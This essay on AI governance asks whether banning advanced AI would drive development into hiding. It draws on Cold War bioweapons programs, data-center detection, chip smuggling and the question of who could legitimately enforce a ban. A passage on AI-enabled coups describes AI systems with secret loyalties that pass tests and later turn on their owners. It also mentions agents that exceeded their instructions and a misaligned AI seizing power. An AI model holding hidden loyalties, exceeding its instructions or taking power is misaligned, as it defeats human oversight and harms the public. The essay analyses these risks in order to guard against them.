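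The Soviet program might have released anthrax and lied about it even without a ban. But the ban probably made the program more secret. Zilinskas says it was classified more highly than even the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal.

The American weapons programs were secret too, but outsiders had more ways to challenge them. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near a testing ground in Utah after the army sprayed nerve gas there. Journalists and members of Congress pursued the matter, and public anger helped prompt the review that led Nixon to end the biological program.

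### Defectors and inspectors

Western governments learned the size of the Soviet program from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but vaccine plants and weapons plants look much the same from above.

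American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government about the program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about it, yet he repeatedly denied that it existed. He invited the two countries to visit four Biopreparat institutes, but the institutes used the months spent negotiating the terms to clean up and prepare cover stories.

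In January 1991, the visitors' hosts at Obolensk kept them out of the plague laboratories by claiming that quarantine rules applied. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said that powder-grinding machines were for salt. The visitors could not prove that the institutes made weapons, but what they saw matched Pasechnik's account. Alibek, who had accompanied them on the Soviet side, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed the deception.

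The United States pressed Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, to admit publicly in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program. He promised to abolish it but left the same officers in charge. That September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to biological sites. In late 1993 and early 1994 the visitors returned to Obolensk and went to three other civilian facilities, where they found test chambers for airborne germs and production halls protected against attack.

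In exchange for visits meant to expose its cheating, Russia insisted on visits of its own, including to two plants of the American drug company Pfizer. Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Other American drug companies came to share its objections, which contributed to the US government's decision in 2001 to reject a proposed inspection system for the Convention.

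The talks with Russia ended in 1996 without a visit to any of its military biological laboratories. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia resumed denying that the offensive program had existed. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified to the US Congress in 2014, and outsiders don't know whether or when the program ended. Results were better on the civilian side, where American and European aid helped convert many of the institutes to ordinary research and gave foreigners access to them. Leitenberg reports that almost no weapons expertise or material seems to have spread to other countries.

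### Why the Soviet Union cheated

One explanation for the Soviet violation is that the treaty had no inspections. Zilinskas lists six reasons for the Soviet decision, including the high chance of keeping the program secret and the cover provided by a large civilian industry that made drugs and animal feed from microbes. The lack of inspections explains how the Soviet Union could sign the treaty and then ignore it at so little risk, but not fully why it did, since the United States signed the same treaty and did not restart its program. Inspections might not have solved the problem, because the Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty that required them.

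Soviet officials also said they were responding to an American program. The KGB told weapons scientists in regular briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American army laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program had ended but may not have passed this on.

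The United States gave the Soviets some reason to doubt that it had ended its offensive biological program. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing the offensive program. White House and CIA officials found out in early 1971 and had the operation stopped by the middle of the year. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former intelligence analyst Garthoff (2000) asked whether the operation had been too clever.

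Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee documents that never mention the deception. The documents are weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision. The interviews are better evidence, but the question remains open. The false messages could have strengthened the case for expansion even if they were not the deciding factor.

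Zilinskas attributes much of the expansion to two men who had something to gain from it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. Stalin and Khrushchev had set it back by supporting Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and forbidding other biologists to teach it. Ovchinnikov is said to have remarked that party leaders would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be invented, but former weapons scientists almost all agreed that he had been the main advocate. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless, and genetic engineering gave him a new argument.

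This explanation fits the timing well, because the army had considered closing the old program in the late 1960s. But the people who told it to Leitenberg and Zilinskas came from the civilian side and knew much more about Ovchinnikov's role than about the generals' discussions.

The weapons may also have seemed useful in themselves. Some of the scientists, who lacked the clearance to know the army's plans, thought it meant to use germs on survivors of a nuclear war or against China, which had far more people than the Soviet Union. Without a missile warhead to carry the germs, the Soviet Union could hardly have attacked survivors in most of the United States. The program was also secret, so it could not deter an attack.

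The most likely explanation is that ambitious scientists and officers wanted the program, the army accepted it as a useful addition, and the lack of inspections made cheating easy. The Soviet program's growth after a weak ban does not prove that the ban created it. The program was already 43 years old when the leaders decided to expand it, and they made that decision before signing the ban.

### Iraq and the United States

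Iraq also signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, and it developed biological weapons in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than anyone ever had in Russia, but Iraq admitted only to small-scale research.

The inspectors then discovered that Iraq had imported many tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan, and Iraq also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads. In 1996 the inspectors had the program's main factory demolished. Iraq had claimed that the factory made animal feed. Inspection did expose the program, though it took four years, even in a defeated country under heavy sanctions.

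The United States, by contrast, ended its program. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military use, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. American and foreign journalists watched the army destroy its stocks. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that the CIA had kept a few grams of shellfish toxin against the president's orders, but nobody found a continuing weapons program. Soviet visitors who toured four American sites in 1991 saw ruined storage bunkers and old filling lines, and claimed that the United States had kept its capability in reserve.

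After the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1979, American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States did not resume its own weapons program. Believing that a rival was breaking the rules was not enough to make a state break them too when it saw little to gain. The Convention was only part of the reason for this restraint, since the United States had ended its program more than two years before signing it.

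### When a ban drives work into hiding

A ban forces developers who would have worked openly to either stop or hide. Suppose a fraction *q* of them stop, and each hidden project is *k* times as dangerous as an open one. The danger from these projects is then (1 − *q*)*k* times what it was before. If hiding doubles the danger of a project, the ban reduces the total danger only if more than half of the developers stop. If secrecy forces projects to be small and slow, *k* may be below 1, and the ban helps even if few developers stop. The developers who hide are probably not typical, because the most reckless or determined are the least likely to stop.

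The three biological programs suggest what to look for when estimating how many developers would hide.

| Condition that favors hiding | Soviet Union after 1972 | Iraq, 1991 to 1995 | United States after 1969 | What to ask about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful people want the work to go on | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Would permitted AI give governments and companies most of what they want? |
| Lawful work can disguise it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Could a forbidden training run pass for an allowed one? |
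| Outsiders cannot check supplies or sites | Yes | No | Partly | Can inspectors account for chips and electricity? |
| Insiders cannot safely speak out | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Can employees report a violation without ruining their lives? |
| Exposure brings little punishment | Yes | No | No | Would other states impose costs, even on a great power? |

Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, but they do rule out some simple answers. All three countries could have disguised the work, so the ability to disguise it does not explain why the United States stopped. Iraq kept hiding its program despite inspections and sanctions, so strong enforcement may not deter leaders who want something badly enough, though it can still catch them.

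The Soviet case is also a limited guide to AI, because the Soviet Union was already making biological weapons in secret before the ban and did not have to go into hiding to continue. Most leading AI developers sell their products openly and compete to hire well-known researchers. Unlike Biopreparat, they would have to give up customers and staff to hide.

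## Whether AI projects would continue in secret

Unlike a company, a government laboratory has no customers to lose by hiding its AI work. But a government that continued after a ban would have to hide its chips, electricity use and staff, and a leading AI project currently needs so much of each that outsiders would almost certainly notice.

### What outsiders can see today

The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of its power draw range from roughly 950 to 1,250 megawatts. Epoch AI measured Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at about 11 square kilometers using satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site this large needs rows of cooling equipment that satellites can see.

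A search for data centers often starts from local reports. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched satellite images of the county. They noticed freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings, which looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal modeled on checks against money laundering, would combine building permits, grid connection requests, job advertisements and water records. Most of the records it lists are American, and a government hiding a project would not publish its own.

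*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect undisguised data centers as small as about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. The estimate comes from one small study, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

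The table shows how long a hidden site would need for a forbidden training run. Proposed agreements would cap training runs at anywhere from 10²⁴ operations, as in the MIRI draft, to 10²⁷. The times assume the chips run at full speed, but real runs can easily take two or three times as long.

| Hidden site | Electricity | What might give it away | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
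|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hotel or hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unless someone disguises them | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | Many signs, all hard to disguise | 3 hours | 4 months |

A strict limit is easier to break unnoticed than a loose one. A disguised site with 10,000 chips could break the MIRI limit in little more than a day, before inspectors could act on a tip. Breaking the looser limit would require keeping the site hidden for years, but its owners would then have a far more powerful model.

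### What makes hiding easier over time

Better algorithms let a secret project use a smaller site. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Newer chips also need less electricity. Colossus 2 uses roughly a third to a half less than H100s do for the same computing power.

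The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. One commenter on it feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on giant data centers could not stop. Another doubted this, guessing that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute. If so, a small hidden laboratory would struggle to discover such an algorithm, but it could still use one that somebody else published.

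An evader could also spread training over many small sites, each working on its own share of the data and exchanging updates with the others over the internet. The original MIRI draft exempted clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s, so an evader could own thousands of such clusters and, if inspectors found one, deny doing anything forbidden. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes counting each cluster's memory as well as its computing power. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites.

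The network would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If each of 20,000 sites had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the network, the network would have about a 14 percent chance of staying hidden for a year. MIRI's cost estimates are less reliable than this argument because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

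A secret project could also skip most of the training by starting from a published or stolen model. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report's conclusion that AI laboratories were not secure enough to stop a state from stealing their models.

### How large a hidden project could be

The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States, it could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, about the size of Colossus 2, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the chips later. That is about 7 percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap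 and Barten count in the world today, so the AI Futures Project must be assuming that the world will have many more by then.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a different method to estimate how large a secret project could be and reach a similar figure. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips probably have many owners, so a million is closer to an upper limit for a secret project than to its likely size.

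Powering a hidden site may be easier than hiding its buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply the 130 megawatts needed by 100,000 H100 chips. If the site used the public grid instead, it would take up only about 1/9,000 of China's generating capacity, based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

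Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that underwater data centers would be hard to find. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think someone cheating on a treaty would more likely build underground or use a disguised factory. Large training runs need constant repairs, and technicians cannot easily replace a cable on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, there were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

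How long a project would stay hidden depends mostly on intelligence agencies, whose abilities outsiders can hardly judge. If they had a 25 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have a 42 percent chance of staying hidden for three years and a 24 percent chance of staying hidden for five. Iraq hid its biological weapons program from inspectors for four years, and the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat for much longer. A large AI project could be harder to hide because, unlike those programs, it could need as much electricity as a small town.

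A hidden project is more dangerous if everyone else has stopped. *AI 2040* would let declared projects keep growing under inspection. It estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centers that owners could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Under a complete halt like the one MIRI proposes, the same secret project could eventually overtake everyone. But letting declared projects grow creates another danger, which the researcher Tom Davidson compares to "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, its members could immediately use a huge stock of chips to race.

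### Export controls as a test

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China, a determined and wealthy rival. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether states could deny compute to later developers.

Smuggling of AI chips took about a year to become serious. Gregory Allen, a researcher who testified to Congress, found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

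Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the total, including $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips that, according to prosecutors, employees of the American server maker Supermicro diverted. Most of the allegations behind this count remain unproven. The rest of the estimate is based on guesses about how much smuggling goes unnoticed and on reports from China's gray market.

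The smuggling has also continued on a smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers bundled the chips into larger contracts and routed them through companies without the proper credentials.

These figures probably overstate what smugglers could do under an agreement. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have had to hide only from foreign investigators. Under an agreement, China would have promised to stop the trade, and inspectors would count chips as they left the factory. But the inspectors would also have to find hundreds of thousands of chips whose locations no foreign government fully knows, and a Chinese government that meant to cheat could leave those chips off its declaration.

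### What the controls slowed and what they provoked

The export controls have clearly made compute scarcer in China. By Epoch AI's estimates, the country had only about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the American share at about 75 percent. The institute's *The H20 Problem* quotes the head of DeepSeek complaining that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. But DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had bought more than 10,000 of the best chips by mid-2022, before the controls began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

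The effect on Chinese models has been smaller. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future (2025) put them three to six months behind American models. In late 2026, the best open Chinese models are still about three to seven months behind, depending on the test, even though China has a tenth of the world's compute. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, attributes this to gaps in the controls and to *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If that is right, an agreement that stopped the leading developers would also leave secret projects with no new models to copy.

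The controls also gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Huawei leads that effort, and the Jamestown Foundation's *China's AI Ambitions* describes the company as still thriving and innovating. When the United States lifted a short ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. According to Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), American officials had warned companies everywhere that buying or using certain advanced Chinese chips might break American law. China's chipmakers still lack the best equipment, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

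The United States loosened its export rules in January 2026, then tightened its policy in November with a rule on rented chips. Nvidia made 250,000 of its H200 chips for Chinese customers. Epoch AI left rentals in foreign data centers out of its smuggling estimate because they were mostly legal at the time.

The record since 2022 is discouraging but not hopeless for a government considering a forced stop. Denying the target access to compute made compute scarce but not unavailable. It also gave the target a reason to build a supply that no outsider controls, which would make a later ban harder to enforce.

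### Why a secret race is not always worse

A simple model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016) suggests that a secret race would not be more dangerous than an open one, even though secrecy hides accidents and prevents inspection.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for a team as a disaster.

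Suppose *n* teams are racing and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. Skill ranges from 0 to *μ*, *s* is each team's level of safety, and *e* is the enmity between teams. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams take fewer precautions as enmity or the number of rivals grows. If *μ* is at least *en*, they take every precaution.

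If every team's skill is public, the size of the best team's lead limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader that is ahead by Δ, the runner-up must accept a safety level lower by at least Δ. Doing so is no longer worthwhile once the leader has cut its own safety to Δ/*e*, so the winner is more dangerous when its lead is narrow. This table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
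|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A secret race most resembles the middle row, and with these values it is slightly safer than an open one. But with two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the open race is safer, with a 42 percent chance of disaster against 56 percent for the secret one. The number of teams usually matters more than what they know, which favors stopping some of them. However, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams makes a weak, reckless winner less likely.

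The model leaves out much of what makes secrecy dangerous. Its teams know how skill is distributed, but people in a real secret race may badly overestimate their rivals, as Rotblat came to think he had overestimated Germany. The model ends with the first AI, so it has no later developers. It also has no regulator, and teams can't learn from each other's accidents. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader noted that some safety work may also make an AI more useful, in which case a team gains less by skipping it.

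The model also covers only what teams know about their rivals' skill, not about their precautions. If inspectors confirmed that every team was being careful, each team would have less reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues themselves say that teams could agree to be safer than they would choose to be alone, and that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach.

### Who would still be running

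If a ban relies on developers to obey it, the careful ones are the most likely to stop. Suppose eight careful developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and two careless ones each have a 20 percent chance. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 46 percent. A ban that stopped seven careful developers and neither careless one would reduce it only to 37 percent, while stopping just the two careless ones would reduce it to 15 percent.

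The American think tank NIPP (2026) expects this kind of selection between countries. It argues that China wants limits on AI because it intends to break them, while American companies would obey because courts would enforce them. The Soviet biological program shows that a government can agree to limits and secretly break them. But the accusations against Supermicro employees suggest that American law does not restrain everyone. Chinese buyers of smuggled chips evaded foreign rules that their own government rejects, so their conduct is weak evidence of whether they would obey a treaty it had signed.

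Denying chips stops developers who lack money or protection, however careful they are. Most of the institutions that C4ADS identified have ties to China's government and defense industry. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the Chinese armed forces buy American chips as well as models distilled from American ones. Other buyers look ordinary. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. So far, evading the controls has indicated wealth and connections more than recklessness.

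The developers most able to continue in secret would therefore be large governments. They might be careful, since a secret government project has no product launch to hurry for and, if its leaders believed that every rival had stopped, no race to win. But they would hurry if they suspected their rivals of cheating too, and nobody outside could check their precautions. Some of this secrecy could happen without a ban. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described a possible future in which China's strongest models stay inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumors.

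A commenter on *AI 2040* pointed out that secret projects would be hardest to manage if someone discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments could then each run superintelligent systems without the other knowing. The agreement would hold only if both governments feared losing control of a superintelligence so much that neither would run one, even if it suspected that the other had.

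## Whether those who stop others would hold unchecked power

Anyone who reliably prevented secret AI projects would have to monitor every country for years and be able to intervene in any of them throughout that time. They might use this power only to stop dangerous AI, but they might also use it to rule.

### Factories can make more chips

An attacker could destroy a company's chips in a day, but the company could buy more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Destroying 94 percent of it then would have returned OpenAI to its level of two years earlier, but with far more money to spend on replacements.

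If someone destroyed every AI chip in the world at once, buyers would have to share what the factories could produce. If the world's stock had been doubling every year, half of the chips would have been less than a year old, so the factories could replace half of the loss within a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest data center companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, so there would be no shortage of money.

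Destroying the factories as well would delay later developers for longer, since factories take years to build. But engineers would still know how to build them, so somebody would have to watch for new ones and keep the means to stop them.

Monitoring would also become more intrusive. If algorithms keep improving at the rate the MIRI drafters cite, work that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 15 in eight years, fewer than their treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Unless a ban on research into better algorithms worked, inspectors who began with large data centers would end up searching offices and homes.

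The people in charge would also change. Suppose someone who means to abuse the system has a 1 percent chance of gaining control of it each year. The chance that this happens at least once is about 10 percent over a decade, 39 percent over fifty years and 63 percent over a century. At 0.1 percent a year, it is still almost 10 percent over a century. A plan that depends on good people being in charge is therefore much safer if it is only needed for a few years.

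### Destroying compute or seizing it

An actor who destroyed all the world's AI chips would destroy its own too, and could no longer run the AI that made the attack possible. It would therefore have little lasting power over anyone, and could not use that AI against whoever built the next chips. In Yudkowsky's example, the microscopic machines might keep destroying chips without any computer directing them, but then perhaps nobody could turn them off. Everyone else, including about a billion users of OpenAI's products, would lose the AI they use today.

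An actor that wanted to keep others from restarting AI development would probably keep some chips for itself. If it kept 1 percent of the world's AI chips and destroyed the rest, it would own all the AI compute left. Destroying other people's GPUs can therefore create a monopoly, as seizing them can, but one with less compute.

Seizure would leave nearly all the chips working under one owner, who could train new models, run millions of copies of existing ones and decide who else may use AI. The world's compute already has few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022.

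Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so a chip's owner is not always its user. The estimates also leave out smuggled chips, and many smaller owners are hard to identify. But the five largest owners are all American, so the US government could gain control of most of the world's compute, apart from whatever these companies keep abroad, by taking them over under its own laws. No other government could gain control of that much compute without attacking another country.

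| Method | What the enforcer holds afterwards | What others lose | What happens if enforcement lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy all chips | No AI of its own | All use of AI | Anyone with a factory can start again |
| Destroy all but a reserve | The only working AI | All use of AI, unless the enforcer shares it | The reserve's owner is far ahead |
| Seize all chips | Nearly all the world's compute | Control over the AI they use | The enforcer, or a thief, can race at once |
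| Inspect chips where they are | Knowledge and a right to object | Freedom to train large models | Many owners can race at once |

Inspection gives the enforcer the least power, because the chips stay with many owners. It also leaves the most compute with people who might break the rules.

### Which enforcers would be legitimate

An enforcer that stopped AI developers worldwide would be governing everybody in at least one respect. Its power would therefore be legitimate only if it met all three conditions (accepted procedures, accountability and the possibility of removal) for the whole world.

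A company that stopped other developers would not face adequate checks on its power. Its leaders gain their jobs by accepted procedures, but these give them no authority over competitors or foreigners. They answer to shareholders, and to the courts and regulators of the countries where they operate. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies have gathered "almost by accident". A board may also be unable to remove a company's leader in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. A company strong enough to disable every rival might be able to ignore its government as well as its board.

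Unlike a dictatorship, a democratic state would meet the conditions at home, because its voters could replace a government that abused its position and its courts could restrain one. But if the United States held the monopoly, the roughly 96 percent of the world's people who live elsewhere could not vote on how it was used.

A coalition with published rules would face more checks. Its members would have consented, and outsiders could read the rules and see when it broke them. The members could replace its officials or stop paying for them. But people in countries that had not joined would have no say, and neither would the citizens of member dictatorships. In the MIRI draft, the council in charge would at first consist of the United States and China, which could agree to excuse each other's violations.

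Published rules restrain a coalition only while somebody can enforce them against it. If all the chips were in one place and run by one staff, that staff could be harder to remove than any national government. Leaving the chips in several countries, each able to shut down its own share, would give the members bargaining power.

### How a small group could take power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. OpenAI's employees had a similar power in 2023, when they overruled the board by threatening to leave.

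In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how AI could remove this protection. In what they call an AI-enabled coup, a very small group, or even one person, takes over a country, possibly an established democracy. They identify three ways in which advanced AI would make this easier:

- A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
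- The leader of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them.
- A few executives or officials could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, hack and persuade until nobody could stop them.

The group might then carry out a military coup, build its own forces, or win office lawfully and dismantle the checks on its power one at a time.

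Davidson and his colleagues propose that developers write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, have auditors check their models for secret loyalties, and share access to the best ones with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

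If one group stopped all others from building powerful AI, governments would have only one supplier. Auditors who need a strong AI to help them look for hidden loyalties would have to borrow one from the group they are auditing. That group could still give courts, legislatures and other governments access to its systems, but they would depend on it to keep that access open.

Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, and today's systems could not replace an army. A plotter might not trust AI agents after they repeatedly exceeded their instructions in the summer of 2026. But their unreliability would not protect everyone else, because someone who armed AI systems and dismissed the people able to oppose them would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

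Amodei treats the danger of unchecked power as a reason to restrain everyone, including governments he would rather see ahead. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be ready for it (Kahn, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he opposed giving China's AI industry a boost but said that democracies could abuse powerful AI too. He called for laws to protect civil liberties and great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Another of his essays, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists the state's place in the balance of power as one of five policy areas that need rethinking.

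He therefore wants some countries to stay ahead, but with limits on how they use their lead. These aims are compatible only if the limits are in place before the lead becomes decisive. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticizes him for treating the commercial race as a force of nature instead of a choice that leaders like him make.

### When global enforcement might be justified

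Some dangers could be bad enough to justify accepting unchecked power. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Some people would use it, so governments would have to ban everyday materials and watch everyone closely, or cities would be destroyed.

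His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, states cannot reliably solve global problems that affect their vital interests, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

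He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a disaster of this size could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government.

The problem of later developers has two forms in Bostrom's terms. If small groups could build a catastrophic AI, states would need policing good enough to stop all of them. If only a few states could build one, but the first to strike would win, the world would need a body able to stop states. Bostrom also notes that caution by the first group to reach a risky technology helps only if careless groups do not rush in after it.

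Nick Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and an AI reports suspicious behavior to officers. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Stopping AI developers requires nothing like this today, because they need rare chips and large buildings. It would require surveillance closer to his example if ordinary computers could handle dangerous training runs.

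His argument for policing also supports only the power to suppress actions that almost everyone strongly opposes, such as blowing up a city. Many governments, companies and customers want more capable AI, so the argument would not support a ban on training it until far more people agreed that a particular kind of training was deadly.

Bostrom's hypothesis does not require the power to be legitimate. He writes that it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety measures on the world in an emergency. But he warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. He adds that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and make everyone else timid.

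He gives no overall verdict. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the strength of the case for enforcement is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance therefore has a much weaker reason to accept these dangers than someone who gives it 90 percent.

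Bostrom doubts that waiting until the danger is clear would work, because surveillance systems and treaties take years to build and a discovery could spread in days. States could build a surveillance system early and leave it mostly unused, but that would still make oppression easier, since whoever came to power later could use it. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

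### Ending the danger and handing back the choice

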